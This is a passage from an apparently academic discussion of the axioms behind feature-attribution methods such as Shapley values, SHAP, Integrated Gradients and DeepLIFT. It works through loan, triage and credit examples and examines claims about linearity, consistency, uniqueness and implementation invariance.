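Linearity affects the attributions of any model, because we can write any model as a sum. It therefore affects the attributions of a random forest, even though most people who use one never see its trees and have no reason to care whether the trees' attributions add up. The loan model, for example, is the sum of $10I$, $10S$ and $20IS$. With the all-zero baseline, efficiency and the null-player property assign the $10I$ to income and the $10S$ to savings, and symmetry splits the $20IS$ equally between them. Additivity lets us add these results to get the attributions of the whole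 model.

Kumar and colleagues object that the sum of two games is not especially meaningful. They cite the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called additivity "mathematically convenient" and considered it a much less harmless assumption than symmetry or the null-player property. Players in a game could at least join two ventures and collect both payoffs, but a loan applicant has only one score, which we chose to split into three terms.

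Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, argue that efficiency and additivity make the Shapley value an average over all sets of features. They criticise this because a feature can do well in the average while adding nothing to the best set. Deriving the average also requires the null-player property, since a rule that gives every feature an equal share of the total is efficient and additive but ignores marginal contributions.

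Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity by describing attributions as a "forced linearization" of the model, which should preserve any linear structure the model already has. Kumar and colleagues partly concede the point. They consider a rule that gives null players zero and divides the total equally among all other features. This rule satisfies the other axioms but not additivity. For the model $10I + 30S$, it gives income and savings 20 each, so the attributions don't show which feature matters more.

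But other rules that violate additivity handle linear models well. One divides the total in proportion to what each feature contributes alone. For $10I + 30S$ it gives 10 and 30, the same as the Shapley value. For $10I + 30S + 20IS$ it gives 15 and 45, whereas the Shapley value gives 20 and 40. The formula for the score gives no reason to prefer either answer. In practice, though, the proportional rule fails when the separate contributions cancel, as in $10I - 10S + 20IS$, because it would have to divide by zero.

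Additivity is more than a convention when the user cares about the parts of a prediction. Suppose a hospital predicts the cost of a stay as the sum of a ward cost and a drug cost. If age accounts for \$2,000 of the ward cost and \$500 of the drug cost, a manager will expect it to account for \$2,500 of the total. A method without additivity may give her a different figure.

Kumar and colleagues also discuss the model $f = x_1x_2$, where the features are independent and have mean zero. For a person with $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, each feature gets an attribution of 0.5, although raising $x_2$ by 1 would add 10 to the output and raising $x_1$ by 1 would add only 0.1. This is a limitation for someone deciding what to change, but additivity does not cause it. The expected output is zero when only one feature is known, whichever it is, so the two are interchangeable in the value function, and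 symmetry and efficiency alone force the equal split.

### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

Many classifiers compute log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and convert them into a probability $p$. This conversion is not linear, so the attributions for an ensemble's members add up only on the scale on which the ensemble combines their outputs. Gradient-boosted trees usually add log-odds, while random forests usually average probabilities.

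Suppose a model predicts a disease from two yes/no symptoms, with log-odds of $-3 + a + 3b$. The patient has both symptoms and the baseline has neither, so the attributions are 1 and 3 in log-odds. The predicted probability is 0.047 with neither symptom, 0.119 with $a$ alone, 0.5 with $b$ alone and 0.731 with both. The Shapley values of the probability are therefore

$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\big[(0.119 - 0.047) + (0.731 - 0.5)\big] \approx 0.151,$$

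$$\phi_b = \tfrac12\big[(0.5 - 0.047) + (0.731 - 0.119)\big] \approx 0.532.$$

A clinic could also turn the probability into a yes/no decision with a cut-off, and explain that instead.

| Explained output | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 3 |
| Probability | 0.151 | 0.532 |
| Decision, cut-off 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decision, cut-off 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Decision, cut-off 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Symptom $b$ counts three times as much as $a$ in log-odds and 3.5 times as much in probability. For the decision, the ratio depends on the cut-off. Either symptom alone is enough at a cut-off of 0.1, only $b$ is enough alone at 0.3, and both are necessary at 0.6.

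Rescaling the log-odds attributions to sum to the change in probability gives 0.171 and 0.513. Their ratio is still 3, so they are not the Shapley values of the probability. Rescaling can still change a global ranking, because the scaling factor differs from person to person. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) rescales a tree model's log-odds attributions in a similar way, and the order of the most important features changes.

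A clinician who thinks in probabilities can misread attributions whether they are given in probabilities or log-odds. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives an example from emergency triage in which a patient's notes contain two redundant warning signs. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper treats the small change in probability as a distortion and recommends log-odds. Yet the small change is correct for this patient, who is almost certainly an urgent case either way. It is misleading if the clinician concludes that the sign is weak evidence in general. For a patient with a probability of 0.5, the same drop of 1.7 in log-odds would lower the probability to 0.15. Log-odds measure the strength of evidence better, but few people find them intuitive. It may help to explain that a drop of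 1.7 divides the odds by about 5.5.

A feature's attribution can be negative in log-odds but positive in probability. Suppose a model with a single feature gives three people log-odds of −2, 1 and 5. The mean is 1.33, so the feature lowers the middle person's log-odds by 0.33. The corresponding probabilities are 0.12, 0.73 and 0.99, with a mean of 0.61, so the feature raises that person's probability by 0.12.

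Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often such disagreements occur in a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features, simulating a million cases for each setting. The results below are for a moderate spread of log-odds centred on zero.

| Outputs compared | Different sign | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| log-odds and probability | 6.5% | 3.5% |
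| probability and decision | 17.5% | 3.4% |
| log-odds and decision | 21.6% | 7.0% |

Log-odds and probability almost never disagreed when the log-odds varied very little, because the curve that connects them is nearly straight over a short range. The percentages depend on the simulated data and may be quite different for real models with many features.

Kumar and Chandran advise analysts to explain whichever output people use. For a lender who accepts or rejects applicants at a cut-off, that output is the decision. But they show that attributions for the decision change abruptly at the cut-off, so two nearly identical applicants can get very different explanations. If a rejected applicant is compared with a single baseline that the lender would also reject, both decisions are the same, so there is no difference to explain.

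Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, avoid both problems by keeping the log-odds of default as the output but comparing the refused applicant with people who only just passed. The attributions then sum to the average difference between her log-odds and theirs. American credit rules require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them of their right to obtain them, and the official guidance mentions comparisons of this kind. If the lender converts log-odds into points by a linear formula and keeps the same comparison group, every attribution changes by the same factor and the main reason stays the same, whereas converting log-odds into probabilities could change the main reason.

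Even then, the main reason can depend on the comparison group. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, one applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available credit. The delinquency was the main reason when she was compared with a broad group of people who had just passed, but her use of credit was the main reason when she was compared with those whose delinquency histories were more like hers.

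"In log-odds" is ambiguous when the value function averages over people, because it can average their log-odds or average their probabilities and convert the result to log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a group in which half have log-odds of 0 and half have 4. The average log-odds are 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. Averaging the log-odds keeps the attributions linear in the model's score. A credit analyst who wants to know how likely default is, given what she knows about the applicant, needs the average probability instead.

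The choice of output also matters when researchers compare attribution methods. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires all the methods in a comparison to explain the same output, because otherwise their attributions could differ simply because the outputs are different.

### Accuracy and explained variance

Kumar and colleagues mention two traditions of global attribution. Lipovetsky and Conklin divided the explained variance ($R^2$) of a linear regression among its predictors, and Owen and Prieur divided the total variance of a function's output.

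The variance of a model's output is not linear in the model. Adding two copies of a model together quadruples the variance, so every attribution quadruples instead of doubling. Adding a model to its own negative leaves no variance, although each of the two has some. An analyst therefore can't obtain a forest's variance attributions by averaging those of its trees.

Additivity still holds across people when the quantity being attributed is the average loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are on average. A feature's global attribution is then the average of its attributions for individuals, and an auditor can calculate it separately for men and women or for each branch of a bank.

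Explaining a model's loss shows whether each feature moved the prediction in the right direction, which explaining the prediction alone does not. A common choice is the logarithmic loss, which is $-\ln p$ if the patient has the disease and $-\ln(1-p)$ if not. If the patient with both symptoms has the disease, symptom $a$ lowers the loss by 0.65 and $b$ by 2.08. If she is healthy, $a$ raises the loss by 0.35 and $b$ by 0.92. The prediction and its attributions are the same in both cases. Feature rankings can also differ between predictions and loss. In one of Fryer and colleagues' simulations, the same feature ranked first for predictions and last for loss.

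Loss attributions require the true outcome, so a doctor who has not yet made a diagnosis cannot use them. They suit a developer or auditor who is checking past predictions.

### Models with several outputs

A model may predict several diseases, or a patient's age and metabolic risk together. Analysts usually compute a separate set of Shapley values for each output. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) considers methods that give each feature a list of numbers, one per output. It proves that the usual approach is the only one that satisfies the classical axioms of efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property and linearity for the whole list.

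To see why, suppose income and savings together add 20 points to one output and nothing to another, and neither has any effect alone. All other features are null players and get (0, 0). Symmetry gives income and savings the same pair of numbers, and efficiency requires the two pairs to sum to (20, 0), so each must be (10, 0), and no credit can move to the other output. Any value function is a sum of simple pieces like this one, and linearity extends the result to the sum. Biccari and colleagues point out that a method could combine outputs if it did not satisfy linearity, or if it satisfied efficiency only for a weighted sum of the outputs.

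Explaining each class separately is enough to answer many multi-class questions. For example, a doctor may ask why a model gives pneumonia a higher score than flu. Linearity lets her subtract the attributions for flu from those for pneumonia. If fever adds 2 to both scores, its attribution for the difference is zero, so fever did not favour either diagnosis. When the outputs are class probabilities, each feature's attributions sum to zero across all the classes, because the probabilities always sum to 1.

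Separate explanations are not enough when the user's question combines the outputs non-linearly. Suppose one symptom makes a model predict bleeding, another makes it predict infection, and a surgeon postpones the operation if the model predicts either. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom gets an attribution of 1 for its own complication, which makes 2 in total, but there is only one postponement. To explain the postponement, the surgeon has to define "either complication" as an output of its own, and each symptom then gets 1/2. The label that a multi-class model ranks first and a prediction that two biomarkers will both be abnormal also have to be defined as separate outputs.

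Biccari and colleagues trained a neural network on blood tests and clinical measurements from 15,931 people to predict age, a metabolic risk score and sex together. Its feature rankings were similar to those of three separately trained networks, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.95. Glucose was important for both age and metabolic risk, but a biologist cannot tell from the attributions whether the network uses it in one internal calculation that serves both predictions or in two unrelated ones. Choosing a new output to explain can't easily provide this information. Biccari and colleagues leave open whether a different set of axioms could capture such dependencies.

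## Consistency and the claim that it singles out one method

Consistency compares one feature's attributions in two models. If every marginal contribution of the feature is at least as large in the new model as in the old one, its attribution must not fall. With value functions $v$ for the old model and $w$ for the new one,

$$w(T \cup \{i\}) - w(T) \,\ge\, v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T) \ \text{ for every } T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi_i(w) \ge \phi_i(v).$$

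Lundberg and Lee took the property from the game theorist H. Peyton Young, who introduced it in 1985 as strong monotonicity. Young was thinking of games that change over time, such as a group of towns whose shared costs change. The property says that a player who now adds more to every group should not get a smaller share than before.

If a feature's contributions are the same in both models, the condition holds in both directions, so the feature's attribution must also be the same. The rule that divides the total in proportion to what each feature contributes alone violates this requirement. With the all-zero baseline, income adds 10 points without savings and 30 points with them in both the usual loan model and $10I + 30S + 20IS$, but the rule gives income 20 in the first model and 15 in the second. The Shapley value gives income 20 in both.

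"At least as large" refers to signed numbers. If a debt lowers the score by 30 points in the old model and by 50 in the new one, its contributions have fallen from −30 to −50, and consistency requires that its attribution not rise. The informal version, that a feature with more impact must not lose credit, is therefore accurate only for features that raise the output.

### The fever and cough trees

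*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the best-known argument for consistency. It compares two small decision trees that score a patient's risk of a disease. Each row of the table covers a quarter of the patients, and the true outcomes equal the predictions.

| Symptoms | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| fever only | 0 | 0 |
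| cough only | 0 | 10 |
| both | 80 | 90 |

Model B is the same as Model A except that it adds 10 points for a cough, so it relies more on cough. Model A splits the patients by fever first and then by cough. Model B splits by cough first because the extra points make cough more informative.

Popular software for tree models reports a measure called gain, which adds up how much the splits on a feature reduce the prediction error. In Model A, predicting the mean of 20 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1,200. After the split on fever, the predictions are 0 and 40 and the error is 800, so fever's gain is 400. The splits on cough remove the remaining error, so cough's gain is 800. In Model B, the error starts at 1,425 and falls to 800 after the split on cough, so cough's gain is 625. Fever's gain is the remaining 800. Cough therefore has a lower gain in Model B than in Model A, although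 Model B relies on it more.

Lundberg and colleagues also found this fault in counting the splits on each feature and in the Saabas method. The Saabas method follows a single patient down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the mean prediction at its split. For a patient with both symptoms, the mean prediction goes from 20 to 40 to 80 in Model A and from 25 to 50 to 90 in Model B.

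| Measure | Fever in A | Cough in A | Fever in B | Cough in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Number of splits | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Saabas, patient with both symptoms | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Shapley value, patient with both symptoms | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Average size of the Shapley values | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Rise in error when the column is shuffled | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |

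The first three measures fail because they depend on the order of the splits. Most of the points require both symptoms, so whichever symptom comes second gets more credit, and cough comes second in Model A but first in Model B. If Model A had split on cough first, its gains would have been 400 for cough and 800 for fever, with the same predictions. The Shapley value averages over both orders. Cough adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second in Model A, and 25 and 45 in Model B, so its average rises from 30 to 35.

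Consistent attributions can be computed quickly for tree models. The TreeSHAP algorithm in the same paper took 0.08 seconds on a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth ten.

Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people recruited online to divide the 60-point rise in Model A between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. This supports symmetry, but it isn't evidence about consistency, because nobody saw Model B.

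### Who compares models

A developer compares attributions across models when she has to choose between two versions of a model or explain to a manager what a retrained version does differently. If she uses gain, she could report that the new version relies less on cough when it actually relies on it more. An applicant who has been refused once has only one set of attributions from one model, and consistency alone guarantees nothing about those attributions.

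Consistency is less useful than its name suggests, even to the developer. With ten features, each feature has 512 marginal contributions, one for each subset of the other nine, and the guarantee applies only if none of them falls from one model to the other. Two separately trained forests will rarely meet that condition.

The converse also fails. Suppose the lender replaces $10I + 10S + 20IS$ with $25I + 15S$. The applicant still scores 40, and with the all-zero baseline her income's attribution rises from 20 to 25. But losing her income would now lower her score by 25 points instead of 30, so a higher attribution doesn't show that the new model relies more on income in every situation.

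Another problem is that, when the value function averages over a population, a feature's attribution can fall even though the model responds more strongly to it. Sundararajan and Najmi compare $\sqrt{x} + y$ with $x + y$ for a person with $x = 2$, in a population where $x$ is 1, 2 or 3 equally often and independent of $y$. The second model responds more strongly to $x$ everywhere in this range, but the attribution of $x$ falls from 0.03 to 0 because switching models raises the average output by more than this person's output.

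The effect can even reverse an attribution's sign. Suppose a model gives 0, 10 and 10 points for low, middle and high incomes, and a third of applicants are in each group. The mean is 6.7, so a middle income gets +3.3. If the lender raises the points for a high income to 30, the mean becomes 13.3 and a middle income gets −3.3, even though moving from low to middle income still adds 10 points and moving from middle to high now adds 20 instead of 0. Consistency still holds, because it concerns contributions to the value function, and the middle income's contribution has fallen. If the baseline were a single income below the applicant's, a steeper model could not lower the attribution.

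### What consistency is mistaken for

A consistent method can give a feature a positive attribution even when raising that feature would lower the output. Suppose the benefit of a drug at dose $x$ is $4x - x^2$. At a dose of 3, with a baseline of 0, the benefit is 3. The Shapley value, which is consistent for every model, attributes all of this benefit to the dose, but raising the dose to 4 would reduce the benefit to zero.

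Consistency is also different from repeatability, which means that repeated runs agree. An analyst who estimates Shapley values from randomly drawn orders gets slightly different numbers each time, although the exact values are consistent. A rule that gives every feature an equal share is repeatable but inconsistent. Sampling can also make a consistent method look inconsistent. If the analyst draws only one order for each tree, cough may get 40 in Model A and 25 in Model B. Using the same order for both models prevents this, because cough then gets either 20 in Model A and 25 in Model B, or 40 in Model A and 45 in Model B. Giving similar attributions to similar inputs is a separate property called robustness.

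Demand monotonicity is the property most easily confused with consistency, since both are called monotonicity. It applies when comparing two inputs to the same model. If the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. People who compare two applicants need this property, as does an applicant who compares her explanation with last year's.

Integrated Gradients violates consistency. Suppose a lender sets a loan limit equal to the smaller of income and collateral, and the baseline is zero for both. An applicant with an income of 1 and collateral of 3 has a limit of 1, and Integrated Gradients attributes all of it to income. If her income rises to 5, the limit rises to 3, and the method now attributes all of it to collateral. The increase in income therefore lowers income's attribution from 1 to 0. Under the Shapley value, income's attribution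 rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

Shapley values can also violate demand monotonicity if they use the conditional value function. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example $f = 100x + y$ in a population where the pairs $(1, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are equally common. For a person with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the attribution of $y$ is 16.1. If $y$ rises to 1, the output rises by 1 but the attribution of $y$ drops to −7.9. This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only together with $x = 1$, so the method credits $y = 0$ with some of the 100 points that come from $x$. A reader who compared the two attributions would conclude that raising $y$ lowers the output.

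### The uniqueness theorems

Shapley's original theorem is that only one rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player property. The proof, as Sarpong and Commey summarise it, splits any value function into simple pieces and divides each as we divided $10I$, $10S$ and $20IS$ in the loan model.

Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a shorter list of properties: efficiency, symmetry and consistency. His list omits linearity, which critics consider a mathematical convenience. But the Shapley value is linear, so anyone who accepts Young's three properties must also accept linearity.

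The fever and cough trees show how the proof works for two features. Suppose a third tree, Model C, gives 10 points for either symptom alone and 100 for both. Its mean is 30, so a patient with both symptoms is 70 points above it. The symptoms are interchangeable in Model C, so efficiency and symmetry give each of them 35. Cough adds 25 when it comes first and 45 when it comes second, exactly as in Model B. By consistency, cough must also get 35 in Model B, and efficiency gives fever the remaining 30 of the 65 points, so both attributions match the Shapley values.

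None of the three properties is superfluous, since each of the other rules in this table lacks only one.

| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes |
| One fixed order for all models | yes | no | yes |
| Banzhaf value | no | yes | yes |
| Equal share for every feature | yes | yes | no |

Lundberg and Lee brought Young's theorem into machine learning. They claimed that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They argued that symmetry was redundant because it follows from the other properties, and concluded that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. In *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), they used the result to present SHAP as the only consistent and locally accurate method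 based on conditional expectations.

### A consistent method that is not the Shapley value

The claim is false. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a method that satisfies all three properties and differs from the Shapley value. The method removes the features one at a time in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in the output.

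His example has two features. The output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. Removing the first feature lowers the output from 3 to 1, so the first feature gets 2. Then removing the second lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the second gets 1. The Shapley value gives each feature 1.5 because they are interchangeable.

Each of the three properties is easy to check:

- **Local accuracy.** The drops add up to the whole output.
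- **Missingness.** The method gives zero to any feature marked as absent.
- **Consistency.** A feature's attribution is always the same one of its marginal contributions. If none of its contributions falls, neither does that one.

The argument for consistency also applies to any weighted average over feature orders, provided that the weights don't depend on the model. The asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues, which put causes before effects, are therefore consistent and locally accurate too. A method that uses a single fixed order is also consistent. The Saabas method isn't, because it takes its single order from the tree, so the order can change when the model does.

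Van Batenburg traces the error to a step in which Lundberg and Lee exchange two features. The step is valid only if renaming features leaves their attributions unchanged, which amounts to assuming symmetry.

He also found a smaller problem with features marked as absent. Suppose a present feature and an absent one appear interchangeable in the value function. Missingness requires the absent feature to get zero, and symmetry then requires the present one to get zero too, so local accuracy fails if the output has changed from its starting value. His corrected theorem therefore applies symmetry and consistency only to present features. With those restrictions, the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and consistency. For an ordinary table with no features marked as absent, the only change is that symmetry must be included among the required properties.

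Sundararajan and Najmi had already published a counterexample in 2020, using the product of three yes/no features that are nearly always 0 in the data. For a person with all three equal to 1, the Shapley value gives each feature about a third of the output, while adding the features in a fixed order gives almost all of it to the last one. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) and Sarpong and Commey (2026) still state the theorem without symmetry.

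Symmetry matters even to somebody who never compares two models. Lundberg and colleagues argue that nobody can meaningfully compare the attributions of different features without consistency, but consistency alone is not enough. A rule that always puts cough first gives cough an attribution of 20 in Model A and 25 in Model B, as consistency requires. In Model B it gives fever 40, ranking fever above cough although cough has the larger effect.

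We can rule this out by swapping the roles of fever and cough in Model B. Cough's contributions then fall from 25 and 45 to 20 and 40, so by consistency its attribution must not rise. If attributions don't depend on how features are named, cough's attribution after the swap equals fever's before it. Cough's attribution in Model B must therefore be at least as large as fever's. A patient with one prediction can use this conclusion, but it depends on equal treatment of features as much as on consistency.

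### Unique for a given value function

Adding symmetry repairs the theorem, but a unique method is not necessarily the right one. The theorem assumes that someone has already chosen a value function. In the loan example, income received 20, 12.5 or 5.83 points depending on the value function, and each number is the only one the axioms allow for its value function. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many versions of the Shapley value make the uniqueness result meaningless as a reason to choose any of them.

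Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that the axioms govern only how to aggregate a value function. They illustrate this with the model $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, whose features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the features have a correlation of 0.5 and the input is $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$, the output is 5 and the Shapley values are as follows.

| Value function | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
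|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 3.75 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Interventional | 2.75 | 1.75 | 4.5 |
| All-zero baseline | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Il Idrissi and colleagues favour a more elaborate value function, based on a different kind of projection, because its attributions are closer to the model's formula. Here it gives 3 and 2, the same as the all-zero baseline. Staying close to the formula is a reasonable aim, but Young's theorem doesn't require it, and an analyst who wants to know what the data reveal about $x_2$ might reject it.

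### Unique under a different list

Sundararajan and Najmi try to improve on this by stating the axioms for the model itself, with a baseline as an additional input. For continuous features, the classical axioms no longer single out one method. Shapley values with a single baseline and Integrated Gradients both satisfy efficiency, linearity, symmetry and zero attribution for unused features. Any weighted average of the two also satisfies these axioms, so infinitely many methods do.

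They therefore borrow further axioms from Friedman and Moulin's cost-sharing results. To apply these results to models, they shift the baseline to zero and write the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease. Each function can be treated as a cost, and linearity lets them subtract one set of shares from the other. Both theorems require the classical axioms, affine scale invariance and some technical conditions. Adding demand monotonicity to these leaves only the Shapley value with a baseline, while adding proportionality instead leaves only Integrated Gradients.

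Proportionality concerns models that depend only on the sum of their features. Suppose a model takes the balances of two savings accounts, in thousands of dollars, and outputs the cube of their sum. With balances of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, the output is 216.

| Method | First account | Second account | Per thousand dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 180 | 36 | 36 and 36 |
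| Shapley value | 170 | 46 | 34 and 46 |

Since the model does not distinguish between the accounts, it is hard to see why a dollar in the smaller one should count for more. The Shapley value produces this result because it adds each account in one step. If we treat each thousand dollars as a separate player, the six players are interchangeable and get 36 each, as with Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi show more generally that if we divide every feature into ever smaller steps and apply the Shapley value to the steps, the attributions for a smooth model approach those of Integrated Gradients.

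An analyst explaining the two accounts has a reason to want proportionality, while someone explaining the loan limit to an applicant whose income has risen has a reason to want demand monotonicity. The two theorems single out different methods, so no method can have both properties along with the rest of the list. Neither theorem helps to choose the baseline.

Other sets of axioms also single out Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey report that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn added three more such results in 2025, each using different axioms. Sarpong and Commey count this in the method's favour, but note that every such result depends on choosing the class of methods and the path from baseline to input in advance.

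### Nearly unique for nearly linear models

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show how much follows without symmetry or consistency. They assume only efficiency, linearity and zero attribution for unused features, with a fixed baseline. If a model uses a single feature, all the others get zero, so that feature gets the whole difference between output and baseline output. Linearity extends this to sums of such models, including every linear model. A smooth model is a linear model plus a remainder that comes from its curvature, so

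$$\phi_i(f) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i) + \phi_i(\text{remainder}).$$

With a baseline of zero, the first term is the gradient multiplied by the input, which is itself a simple attribution method. If the remainder's attribution is small, any method that satisfies the three axioms must give attributions close to those of this simple method.

The next table compares a loan model that has a very small interaction with the usual loan model. Each cell lists the attributions for income and savings, computed with the all-zero baseline.

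| Method | $10I + 10S + 0.2IS$ | $10I + 10S + 20IS$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value or Integrated Gradients | 10.1, 10.1 | 20, 20 |
| Fixed order, income first | 10, 10.2 | 10, 30 |
| Gradient times input | 10.2, 10.2 | 30, 30 |

The choice of method changes income's attribution by a factor of three in the usual model but hardly matters in the nearly linear one.

To bound the remainder's attribution, Taimeskhanov and Garreau also assume that a small change in the model's outputs can change the attributions only by a proportionate amount. The Shapley value with a baseline meets this condition because it is an average of differences between outputs. Integrated Gradients does not, because a small but steep ripple in the model can change the gradients a great deal while barely changing the outputs. A similar bound still holds for Integrated Gradients when the model is nearly linear, because the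 gradient then barely changes along the path. The published bound grows with the number of features, so it may be too loose to be useful for a model whose inputs have thousands of pixels.

They infer that efficiency and zero attribution for unused features are too restrictive, and keep only linearity. One of their worries is that every method that satisfies the axioms might share known defects of gradient times input, such as its tendency to highlight edges in images whatever the model does. This seems too pessimistic. For a linear model, most people would accept each coefficient times the feature's distance from the baseline as the correct attribution, so agreement there counts in the axioms' favour. When a model is strongly curved, the theorem no longer requires the methods to give similar attributions.

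### Axioms as explicit choices

Sarpong and Commey defend axioms without claiming that they identify the correct method. They argue that when two methods disagree about a prediction, the user should ask which axioms to keep, because asking which method is right is usually pointless. Stating the axioms turns a dispute that no experiment can settle into a modelling decision. The loan limit and savings account examples support this view. Two analysts who disagree about Integrated Gradients can discover that one wants to compare applicants and the other wants to treat every dollar alike, and they can discuss that without running another benchmark.

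The defence works only if the list of axioms is complete. A user who believes that local accuracy, missingness and consistency alone force her to use the Shapley value will not notice that she has also decided to treat all features equally. She would want to reconsider that decision if she knew that one feature causes another.

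## Invariance to implementation and units, and robustness to small changes

Implementation invariance requires two models to have the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, even if they work differently inside. This differs from consistency, which compares models that respond differently to a feature. Economists who studied cost sharing didn't need to state implementation invariance because they worked with the cost function itself, but a neural network also has internal steps, and some attribution methods use them.

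### Two networks that compute the same function

Suppose a lender estimates how much an applicant can repay each month, in thousands of dollars. It takes her income $I$, subtracts 1 for living costs and $D$ for payments on existing debts, and replaces any negative result by zero. A network can do this in one step or in two:

$$\text{one-step: } \max(0,\ I - 1 - D), \qquad \text{two-step: } \max\big(0,\ \max(0,\ I - 1) - D\big).$$

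The two networks give the same output for every income and debt payment. If the applicant earns 3 and pays 1, both output 1. At the baseline, where both features are zero, both output 0.

DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, compares each unit's value in a network with its value at the baseline. It divides the change in a unit's output by the change in its input, and multiplies these ratios on the way back to the features. In the one-step network, $I - 1 - D$ rises from −1 to 1 but the output rises only from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1/2, so income gets 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and debt gets −0.5. In the two-step network, $I - 1$ rises from −1 to 2 and the inner unit's output rises from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 2/3. The ratio at the last step is 1, so income gets 3 × 2/3 = 2 and debt gets −1.

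| Method | One-step network (income, debt) | Two-step network (income, debt) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Shapley value | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

Apart from the loan setting, this example comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who report that layer-wise relevance propagation also explains the two networks differently. They attribute this to the chain rule, which holds for gradients but not in general for the finite steps these methods use. Along a single chain of units, the finite steps do multiply correctly because the intermediate changes cancel. The rule can fail where several features meet in one unit, as income and debt do here. The resulting error shrinks as the steps get smaller. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT with its "Rescale" rule, the version used above, approaches Integrated Gradients when the steps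 are small.

An applicant or an auditor wants to know how the output depends on income and debt, and that dependence is the same for both networks. If their attributions differ, a lender can change its explanations by rewriting its code. Explanations can also change by accident. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and that the random starting values used in training may decide which one results.

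Someone debugging a particular network may want attributions that depend on its implementation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that without implementation invariance, attributions may carry information about a model's architecture. DeepLIFT's 2 and −1 reflect that the two-step network computes income after living costs in a separate unit, which matters to an engineer who wants to reuse that unit. But these attributions also depend on the function the network computes, and she can't tell the two influences apart. She would do better to specify the unit and explain the output in terms of it and debt. The unit goes from 0 to 2 and debt from 0 to 1, and Integrated Gradients then attributes 2 to the unit and −1 to debt.

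An invariant method can also reveal a design fault if the fault affects the function. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and noticed that several atoms in the same molecule had identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

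*Four Axiomatic Characterizations* lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy the property. Exact Shapley values do, but not all methods called SHAP do. DeepSHAP, the fast version for neural networks, relies on DeepLIFT and can violate the property for the same reason. TreeSHAP's branch-based option has a similar problem. Suppose that of 100 past applicants, 45 have both a good income and savings, 45 have neither, 5 have only income and 5 have only savings. A tree outputs 1 for applicants with both, and it can split on either feature first.

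In the tree that splits on income first, if we know only that an applicant has savings, the algorithm averages over the two income branches, which hold 50 people each, and gets 0.5. If we know only that she has income, it gets 45/50 = 0.9. For an applicant with both, income therefore gets 0.475 and savings 0.075. In the tree that splits on savings first, income gets 0.075 and savings 0.475. Sundararajan and Najmi report an email in which Lundberg explained that the algorithm assumes "the distribution generated by the tree". Two trees can generate different distributions from the same data. The interventional option gives each feature 0.275 in both trees.

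Implementation invariance does not cover models that agree only on realistic inputs. The three loan models that treated the postcode differently gave every real applicant the same score, but they are different functions.

### Units and zero points

Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when somebody changes a feature's unit or zero point and rewrites the model to match. Let $\tilde f$ be the rewritten model, so that $\tilde f(\ldots, c\,x_i + d, \ldots) = f(\ldots, x_i, \ldots)$ for some $c \neq 0$ and $d$. The property requires

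$$\phi(x, x', f) = \phi(\tilde x, \tilde x', \tilde f),$$

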